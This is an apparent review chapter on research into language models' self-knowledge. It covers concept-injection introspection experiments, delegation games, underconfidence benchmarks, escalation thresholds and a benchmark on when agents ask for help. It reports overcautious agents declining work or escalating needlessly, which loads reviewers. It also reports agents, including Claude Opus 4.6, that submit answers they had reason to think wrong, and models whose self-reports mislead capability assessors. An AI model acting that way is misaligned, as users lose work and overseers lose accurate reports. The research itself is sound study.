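Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, took a different approach and changed the model's internal state directly. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers read and add to. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a concept to these numbers and asked the model whether it noticed:

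1. **Making the vector.** For each of 50 words, such as "bread", Lindsey prompted the model to talk about the word and recorded its activations just before it replied. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread in particular.
2. **Explaining the set-up.** A prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.
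3. **Injecting the concept.** At one layer, Lindsey added the vector $v$ to the model's activations $h$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, so that they became $h + \alpha v$. The injection began just before the question and continued through the reply. On control trials, Lindsey added nothing.
4. **Scoring the reply.** A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection and named the right concept, in that order. A model that wrote about bread for a while and then concluded that someone had injected bread would not pass, because anyone could infer that from its text.

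Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. They reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. This figure may be more relevant to agents, since nobody tells them in advance what kind of internal problem to look for.

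In another experiment, closer to a normal task, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the word's concept into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model more often answered that the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word suited the text.

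*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four criteria for introspection:

- **Accuracy:** the model describes its internal state correctly.
- **Grounding:** the description would change if the state changed.
- **Internality:** the state affects the description directly, and not through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model internally registers a fact about its state before reporting it, and does not simply turn the state into words.

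Lindsey concedes that the experiments support the last criterion only indirectly. The argument for it relies on the model's answer to the yes-or-no question. A bread vector should make a model more likely to say "bread", but nothing about bread should make it say that it has detected a thought.

### Does injection just make "yes" likelier?

Lindsey tested whether any disturbance makes a model more likely to say yes, whatever the question, by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that counting answers is too crude a check. A model gives "yes" and "no" each a score, called a logit. The difference $d$ between the two logits sets the probability of "yes" through the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling, with $d$ in place of $a s + b$.

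Suppose an injection raises $d$, the log-odds of answering yes, by 5 on every question. If the model starts at $d=-10$ when asked whether the earth is flat, its chance of saying yes rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, which is too small a change to notice. If it starts at $d=-2$ on the detection question, the chance rises from 12% to 95%, which looks like introspection even though $d$ rose by the same amount on both questions.

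The post compares the scores directly in 14 open models. On average, injection shifted scores on the detection question no more than scores on the factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions. It mostly pulled the scores towards zero, making the models less sure of whatever they would have answered. When asked about a particular concept, the models leaned towards yes about equally whether the injected concept was that one or a very different one.

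Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found evidence for and against introspection in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Injecting a concept also made the model more likely to answer yes to factual questions, and its apparent ability to detect injections vanished once they subtracted this effect. They then showed it ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A general lean towards yes cannot explain this result, so the model was using information about its own activations, even though its yes-or-no answers had not shown that it could. It could do this only when the concept was injected in the early layers.

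In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation. They switched the injection off before asking the question, so only the model's stored activations could reveal the concept. When they asked the question alone, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a model might read its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The injection hardly changed the probability for questions with obvious answers, though this check has the weakness that the LessWrong post describes. For confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted the probability by up to 26 percentage points.

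The model could also often pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the best prompt, a reading of its late layers identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread". In the comments on the LessWrong post, one of these researchers replied that a bias towards answering yes could not explain such choices, and that the 14-model test had left the injection running while the models answered. The reply is a good answer to the claim that no information about the concept survives, but it leaves open whether the model recognises the concept as injected.

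### Detecting that something is unusual

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed a detection in 54% of usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model gave a false positive in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

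When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less. Its correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than its wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice an anomaly without knowing what it is, and that when the right word appears, it is because the continuing injection pushes the text towards it. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

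At one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. Its detection rate at that setting was higher, so false claims like this don't explain all of the detections, but a user could not safely trust any single report.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results with the list of nine seem to conflict with this, because their injection had stopped before the model chose. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can persist in stored activations and influence a choice without the model recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Lindsey's account also allows that a model may detect that a state is unusual without identifying its content.

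Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect anything internal. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. A model that monitors its activations for tampering should not report an injection in these trials, but Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often did. Both models still could not distinguish injections from manipulated prompts when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer.

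Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent facts about its own representations. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers passed a limit would detect injections reliably without any such representation, so detection rates alone cannot show whether a model introspects in this sense. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues answer that they never claimed this stronger ability, and they have not tested whether their model would confuse injections with manipulated text.

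The practical side of this dispute matters more than the philosophical one for judging an agent's limits. An agent's warning can be useful even if it doesn't identify the problem. But if anything unusual could trigger the warning, including an odd prompt, it would not help a user tell a failing bug fix from an unfamiliar one that works.

### The mechanism and the role of training

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how detection works inside the open model Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey advised the project, so it is not fully independent of the original study. They found a set of "gate" features, patterns of activity in the later layers that push the model to answer no by default. An injection weakly activates a very large number of "evidence carriers" in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates. When they reset the gates to the values they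 have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

They also tested whether a single direction in the activations that pushes the model towards "yes" could explain the result. If it could, reversing a vector that triggers detection should push the model towards "no". But for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions. This is evidence against a single "yes" direction, but weaker evidence against the claim that any disturbance makes a model less sure of its "no", because that effect would also occur in both directions.

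The ability to detect injections depends on how developers train the model after it has learned to predict text. Before this later training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, training on good answers to imitate did not fix this. The model first answered "no" reliably on trials without an injection, while detecting some real injections, after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

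Training can also hide the ability. Removing the part of Gemma's activity linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector that raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no false positives, when permanently added to the model. They think it mainly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects. So when a model denies noticing anything, that is weak evidence that it detected nothing. An agent's confident report that all is well may likewise depend more on how its developers taught it to talk than on what its activations contain.

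### The failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher who tried Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B got no successes in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 controls. At low strengths the model did not mention the injected concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training and does not arise in every large model.

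Lederman and Mahowald's results on the same model suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the failed replication probably used layers too late in the model. Llama's detection rate peaked at 32% for injections at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through the model, and fell to 4% at layer 70. At layer 80, Llama named the right concept in less than 1% of usable replies. The replication used layers 70 to 100, close to where the effect is strongest in Claude. It also tested only two concepts, on a compressed version of the model. The researcher has suggested that studies with looser measures may pick up signals that never reach a model's output, but Lederman and Mahowald scored written replies, some of which named the concept. The results from Gemma and OLMo also make it unlikely that only Anthropic's training produces the ability, though Claude may still be better at reporting it.

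### Games that reward a model for knowing what it knows

Injected concepts are artificial, and a model's statements about itself may only repeat its training text. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids both problems by using games adapted from research on animals. Animals cannot report their confidence, but they can decline a test they expect to fail.

In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's score by either answering each hard question or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. If the model and the teammate each get half of the questions right, delegating at random gives the team a score of 50%. A model that knew exactly which questions it would get right could keep those and pass on the rest. If the teammate got half of the rest right, the team would score 75%.

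Ackerman first tested each model alone, then checked whether it delegated the questions it had missed. Many models did so more often than chance, and newer ones tended to do better, but the effect was small. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between missing a question and delegating it never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same work, gives a maximum of 0.32 without those controls. At that correlation, a model that gets half of the questions right and delegates half would answer 66% of the questions it would get right and 34% of those it would get wrong.

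Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet led its team to a higher score than the stronger member would have got alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. The other models often relied on misleading cues. For example, several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some also had a fixed habit that outweighed any self-knowledge. OpenAI's models nearly always kept too many questions, while Grok 3 delegated too many.

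The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a question it had already answered, told it that the answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing it the original. To succeed, the model must predict its original answer and avoid it. Because a new prompt can change an answer by chance, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told only that its response had been lost. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often in the real game on both sets of questions, and random guessing or picking implausible answers could not explain the difference. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as perfect self-prediction would require.

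These games are closer to an agent's real decisions than concept injection is, because passing a question to a teammate is a simple form of escalation. But they do not establish privileged access. Ackerman controlled for human ratings of difficulty and the model's own guess at how many people would know the answer, but not for how often other models missed the question. In Assunção's coding data, how often other models failed was the best predictor of failure.

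### From an injected concept to a bug fix

When a researcher asks a model about an injected concept, the concept is in the model's activations. But whether a bug fix works depends on code the agent may not have read and tests it cannot see, so the agent could at most learn from introspection how it arrived at the fix. In the qutebrowser task, for example, the patch depended on the exact name of a setting inside Chromium. An agent with useful introspection might notice that it had guessed the name, even if it could not tell whether the guess was right.

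Running the self-prediction test on agents could help connect the two abilities. Two models would receive the same past results and the same full record of an attempt, and each would predict whether the attempt had succeeded. Only one of them would have made the attempt and still have access to its internal states from it. The best tasks would be ones that this agent solves on some runs and fails on others, because a task's difficulty is the same on every run and so cannot explain why one model predicts better.

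Researchers could also apply Lindsey's grounding criterion to confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* looks for signs of success in a model's internal activity, but the model may not use a signal that an outside program can read. To meet the criterion, the agent's stated confidence would have to change when researchers strengthened or weakened such a signal while leaving the task and the patch unchanged. Researchers would also need to check that stated confidence did not shift just as much on unrelated questions, as the "yes" answers did in Llama 3.1 8B.

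Researchers could run an easier test by adding the vector that Macar and colleagues trained to a coding agent and measuring the AUROC of the agent's forecasts before and after. If the agent became much better at noticing injected concepts but no better at separating its good patches from its bad ones, the two abilities would probably have little in common. A fall in the agent's average confidence would not be enough to show that they are related.

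## Underconfident models, and weaker models that know their limits

Some capable models underestimate themselves, denying knowledge or abilities that they have. At least one weak model overestimated its abilities less than stronger models did.

### Facts that GPT-5 says it does not know

The most detailed measurement of this modesty comes from finance. Investors often test a forecasting model on past events, but the test means little if the model has memorized the outcomes, so some ask the model what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model's answer can be trusted. It introduces FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly figures such as inflation, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

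Each model first picked the right value from a short list. A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with a claim that the model knew the answer and once with an admission that it was guessing.

A model can often pick the correct option without remembering anything, so the researchers used two controls to limit this. For 47% of the numerical facts, last month's value was close enough to identify the right option, so they left those facts out of the accuracy score. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they scored raised, lowered and unchanged months separately and averaged the three, which gives a model that always answers "unchanged" a score of one third. With both controls, 1,340 facts remain and blind guessing scores about 27%.

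| Model | Right on controlled facts | Claimed to know (all facts) | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5's 76% and 38% cover different sets of facts, which exaggerates the gap. The researchers' breakdown implies that it claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts. Some of its right answers were also luck. If it knew a share $k$ of the facts and guessed blindly on the rest, then

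$$k + 0.27\,(1-k) = 0.76$$

which gives a $k$ of about 0.67. So GPT-5 knew roughly two thirds of the controlled facts and claimed to know fewer than half.

Educated guessing can't explain much of this. GPT-5's knowledge ends after the third quarter of 2024. It disclaimed every controlled fact after that date and got 33% of them right, only a little above chance. Of the earlier facts it disclaimed, it got 75% right.

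A strict reading of "know" might explain part of the gap. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know an answer, so it may have made that claim only when it was nearly certain. The gap was widest for share prices, where it picked the right value 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the values. For example, it answered that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked 55.51 dollars, which was correct. A person who could pick a price from a list but not recall it unaided might also say they did not know it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if models could answer in their own words or state a probability.

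GPT-4o also claimed to know less than it did, but its disclaimers were more useful, because it answered correctly on only 34% of the facts it said it didn't know. That figure is low partly because GPT-4o knew less to begin with. The small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but scored not far above chance.

### Models that rate themselves like older ones

Newer models seem to underrate their general ability too. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments in which models guessed their own identity and their score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models generally guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's small and cheap line, gave themselves similar scores.

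The models could also identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size or version. Variengien had left out the hidden developer instructions that supply this information in an ordinary chat.

The models then got web access and a place to run code so they could test themselves, but they barely revised their estimates. Most of the revision came from working out when their training text ended and assuming they must have been released later. They made little use of evidence about what they could do.

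Asking a model about the index is awkward because the model can only have read scores published before its training ended, and because it is hard to convert a few solved problems into points on the scale. A similar experiment that asked about success rates on named tasks would be more convincing.

### The outdated self-image hypothesis

Variengien suggests that models' descriptions of themselves come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour. A model first learns to predict text written before it existed, so the AI systems described there are older and usually weaker. Later training on huge numbers of hard tasks may improve its skills without changing how it describes them. Two models trained on similar text would then describe themselves alike even if their abilities differed, and the stronger one would underrate itself more. The scores from Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5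 fit this explanation.

Some models identify themselves as other models. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Qwen3 Coder Flash introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When questioned in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said its name was ChatGPT and its developer was DeepSeek. But a model can get its name wrong and still judge its abilities correctly.

A model's modesty may instead come from training on examples of modest assistants. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compares the text from which models first learn with the example conversations that developers use afterward. The phrase "as an AI language model" is very common in the example conversations but never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens of the earlier training text. However, the Pile dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so its lack of the phrase is weak evidence about newer collections,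 which contain years of writing about chatbots and their failures.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) found that prompt formatting also matters. Eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters produced more "I'm just an AI" disclaimers when the prompt contained the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Adding one direction to a model's activations brought the disclaimers back without the template. An experiment on self-image has to keep the template constant, or it may measure the effect of the markers instead.

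The design that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used in *Alignment Pretraining* could test the hypothesis properly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text with varying amounts of discussion of good and bad AI behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and the effect weakened but persisted after later training.

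To test self-image, researchers could vary what the documents say about ability instead. They would train one model on many accounts of AI failing at long coding tasks and another on as many accounts of AI succeeding, with everything else the same. Both models would then forecast their success on the same tasks and attempt them. If the hypothesis is right, the forecasts will differ much more than the results. If both models are equally underconfident, their later training is a more likely cause. The researchers would need to check the results too, because a model trained only on accounts of failure might give up sooner.

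Researchers could run a less expensive test on finished models by telling a model its name and latest benchmark results, then asking again for a forecast. The correct information should largely fix underconfidence that comes from an outdated self-image, but probably not underconfidence that comes from a trained habit of modesty.

### Too low in general, too high on the task in hand

These findings may seem to contradict the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured in coding agents. They can both be true, even of the same model. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, of which 80 are easy for it and 20 are hard:

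| Tasks | Number | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 75% | 76 (95%) |
| Hard | 20 | 60% | 4 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 72% | 80 (80%) |

The model is underconfident by 8 percentage points over all 100 tasks, but overconfident by 40 on the hard ones. A broad index measures something like the bottom row, which covers all tasks. Kaddour and colleagues chose difficult software tasks, on which agents succeeded 22% to 35% of the time, so their results resemble the middle row, which covers the hard tasks. Claude Opus 5's self-scores on ProgramBench showed both underconfidence and overconfidence.

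The model in the table would also make both kinds of mistake in practice. If a success earned as much as a failure lost, the model would accept all 20 hard tasks and fail 16 of them. If its owner required approval for anything below 80% confidence, it would ask about every task, including the 76 easy ones it would have solved.

Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation. A model's answer about its general ability may be based on text about AI in its training data, while its forecast for a particular bug fix may depend on how simple the bug looks. Nothing makes the model check that the two are consistent.

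### What underconfidence costs

The most obvious harm of underconfidence is that work doesn't get done. Suppose an agent solves 90% of its tasks but estimates its chance of success at 60% on each, and a failure loses three times what a success earns. The contract model sets the threshold for accepting a task at 75%, so the agent declines every task and earns nothing. If it attempted them all, it would earn an average of 0.6 times the reward for a success on each task.

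If the agent asks for approval instead of declining, the extra work falls on the reviewer. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are mistakes. An agent with good judgement might ask about 40 actions, including 8 of the mistakes, so one request in five is a mistake. An underconfident agent might ask about 400, including 9 of the mistakes, or one request in 44. A reviewer who reads the 40 requests carefully catches 8 mistakes, while one who gets bored with the 400 and notices only a third of the mistakes catches 3. The more cautious agent is then less safe, and its records will show that a human approved the 6 mistakes the reviewer missed.

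These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence on how quickly reviewers tire of an agent's questions. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval more often than new users, but that may be because they trust it more. Models do sometimes ask for help unnecessarily in experiments. For example, Grok 3 passed too many questions to its teammate in Ackerman's Delegate Game.

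Underconfidence also misleads anyone who assesses a model by asking it what it can do. In simulated backtests, Qian and colleagues told models to answer as if on a date before each event. This instruction cut the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. On events within its knowledge, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were right. An investor who believed these labels would have mistaken memory for forecasting skill, since GPT-5's accuracy on later events was 39%.

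They recommend measuring what a model knows by testing it on dated facts. They put the end of its knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 level. For Llama 3.3 70B, this was mid-2021, but the model claimed to know facts dated as late as early 2023. When asked directly, it gave its cutoff as December 2023, the date its developer had published, which was a poor guide to what it remembered.

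Assessments of dangerous abilities need the same caution. A model that underrates itself may answer in good faith that it could not break into a company's network, and an assessor who accepts that answer will set the safeguards too low. Developers normally test for well-known dangers, so the risk is greater for abilities that nobody has thought to test. Self-reports can also lead an assessor to underestimate how badly a model might behave. Across nine evaluations, *Strangers to Themselves* found that wording questions in the first person made models' predictions more favourable but no more specific to the model making them.

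### When a weaker model is the safer choice

A weak model can also judge its own abilities more accurately than stronger models do. The usual example is Llama 3 70B. In the July 2025 contract simulation by Barkan and colleagues, it was the least capable model but also the least overconfident, and it earned the most. It gave its highest confidence rating to at most seven of the coding tasks and solved all of those, whereas most models gave theirs to between 50 and 100. Seven tasks are too few to show that its top rating was reliable.

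Barkan and colleagues weighted the tasks in their simulation so that every model could solve half of them. This removed the main drawback of a weak model, which is that it can solve fewer tasks. The result therefore does not show that the weaker Llama 3 70B would earn more than Claude Opus 4 at the same job. Weak models can also be overconfident, as the two Qwen models in FinDendro were.

This made-up comparison accounts for differences in ability. Each agent receives the same 100 tasks and earns 1 point per success. The strong agent can solve 80 and attempts all 100. The two weak agents can each solve only 40. One attempts 30 tasks it can solve and 6 it can't. The other is more selective and attempts 20 it can solve and 1 it can't.

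| Agent | Successes | Failures | Total if a failure costs 1 | If it costs 4 | If it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, attempts everything | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0 | −120 |
| Weak, fairly selective | 30 | 6 | 24 | 6 | −30 |
| Weak, very selective | 20 | 1 | 19 | 16 | 10 |

When failures cost little, the strong agent's extra successes more than make up for its extra failures. The weak agents do better once a failure costs between three and four times what a success earns. But the fairly selective agent loses money when a failure costs more than five times what a success earns, and its owner would then do better to switch it off. When failures are very costly, a weak agent is the safer choice only if it almost never accepts a task it can't do, so it isn't enough to be less overconfident than other models, as Llama 3 70B was.

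The table also assumes that declining a task does no harm. That is roughly true for deleting old files, which can wait until someone has time to check them, but not for reading an urgent hospital scan or defending a company under attack. If each declined task subtracted half of what a success adds, the very selective agent's total at a failure cost of 4 would drop from 16 to about −24, well below the strong agent's total of zero.

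A little self-knowledge would also help the strong agent. If it declined 20 tasks, half of which it would have failed, it would have 70 successes and 10 failures. With a penalty of 4 per failure, it would score 30, more than either weak agent. With a penalty of 10, it would score -30, and the very selective weak agent would still be the better choice.

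## Whether agents act on what they know about their limits

Self-knowledge prevents mistakes only if it changes what an agent does. Several studies from 2026 test whether agents stop, ask or hand over when they have reason to.

### When asking is worth the cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for escalation. Suppose an agent has a chance $p$ of being right, a wrong action costs $c_{\text{error}}$, and asking a human costs $c_{\text{ask}}$ in the human's time. Acting alone costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{error}}$ on average, so the agent should act alone only if

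$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{error}} < c_{\text{ask}}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

If an error loses 10 points and asking loses 1, the agent needs more than 90% confidence to act without asking. At 95%, acting loses 0.5 points on average, so the agent should go ahead. At 80%, acting loses 2 points on average, twice as many as asking.

In the contract model, declining carried no penalty but left the work undone. Here the work gets done either way, but asking takes someone's time. The rule also holds only if the human is always right. If the human is right with probability $q$, the expected loss from asking is $c_{\text{ask}} + (1-q)\,c_{\text{error}}$, and the threshold drops to $q - c_{\text{ask}}/c_{\text{error}}$. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the agent in the example should act alone when its own chance of being right is above 85%.

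The rule works only if the agent's estimate of $p$ is accurate. With a 90% threshold, an agent that overrates its chances by 10 points acts when its true chance is only 80%. An agent that underrates them by 10 points doesn't act unless its true chance is 100%, so it asks about nearly everything. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

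### Thresholds that nobody set

The researchers tested eight models on four kinds of decision taken from real records: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Each model first made a prediction. In a second prompt, the researchers asked it whether to act on that prediction or escalate to a human.

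The first prompt also contained a hint with an accuracy figure, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. Because the hint supplies a probability, the test measures how a model uses a probability separately from how well it estimates one.

Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below shows how bad an error would have to be, under the cost rule, to justify that threshold.

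| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, if asking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite cost |

The models weren't told how bad an error would be. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about as bad as asking two questions, and GPT-5-nano, from the same family, as if it were as bad as asking eleven. According to the fitted lines, the last two models would escalate more than half of the time even if the hint were always right. Neither size nor design predicted a model's threshold for escalating, so a company that swaps one model for another may unintentionally change how often its agent asks.

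The researchers then removed the hints. If a model keeps the same threshold, its new escalation rate shows its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as though it were 97% accurate, although no model averaged above 80%. It was still cautious because its threshold was so high. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 points too low in one condition and 27 points too high in another. A model's escalation rate is therefore poor evidence of how well it can estimate its own accuracy.

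### What stating the costs achieves

Next, the researchers told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They restored the hints and counted how often each model's choice matched the rule:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before the answer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
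| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen barely responded to the costs unless it could also reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning.

Fine-tuning Qwen worked better. The training examples showed, step by step, how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. Qwen then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film questions, which it had not been trained on.

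Without the hint, the trained model went through the same steps with an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time, but this overstates its ability, because when the penalty for an error is 20 or 50 times the penalty for asking a question, almost any realistic estimate leads to asking. At a ratio of four, where the estimate matters, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, so it had learned to act on a probability it was given but not to estimate one itself.

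### Noticing what is missing

In real work, nobody hands the agent a probability. It has to notice a problem for itself, often halfway through. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested this on 300 tasks, half of them software engineering and half database queries. They started with well-specified tasks and had experts build several "blockers" into each, usually three to five. A blocker is a gap that the agent cannot fill by searching or by a sensible guess:

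- **Missing information (42% of blockers).** A user wants to count "quick pit stops" in racing data, but nothing defines "quick".
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A user wants figures for "countries in the Middle East", and people disagree about which countries those are.
- **Contradictory information (22%).** A user asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, a language model that supplied the missing detail if a question addressed a blocker and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The benchmark tests whether an agent notices gaps in its information, which is narrower than testing whether it knows the limits of its skill. But an agent that misses such a gap will still overrate its chances of success.

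The four models in the main experiment solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the details. When they had to notice that details were missing and ask for them, they solved 4% to 24%. GPT-5.5, which the researchers added later, reached 29%.

Asking everything at the start would not have helped much. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task description and ask questions.

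The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, penalises both silence and pestering. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The plain average of precision and recall would be 44%, which would overrate an agent that asks questions indiscriminately.

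| Model | Database: recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Solved | Software: recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 32% | 17% | 27% | 52% | 36% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 44% | 35% | 36% | 48% | 41% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 57% | 39% | 35% | 26% | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 69% | 59% | 27% | 55% | 43% | 48% | 32% |

The sharp drop in solved tasks looks worse than the recall figures because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% of database tasks it solved. An agent can therefore notice most of what is missing and still fail most of its tasks. The scoring is also strict because a question that covers two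 blockers gets an answer to only one.

The GPT models in the main experiment asked fewer than two questions per task and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five questions per task and was the only model that wrote in its reasoning that a task was infeasible, but it still sometimes submitted an answer it had reason to think was wrong.

Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude recognised a limit and carried on regardless, but it had no way to ask in those runs. When it could ask, the rate was 40%, or 8 of 20 failures. The sample is small, but these cases are the most direct evidence that an agent can behave this way.

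### Training a model to ask

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. The model received 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received up to one point, equal to the share of blockers it had uncovered. It received no points for solving the task.

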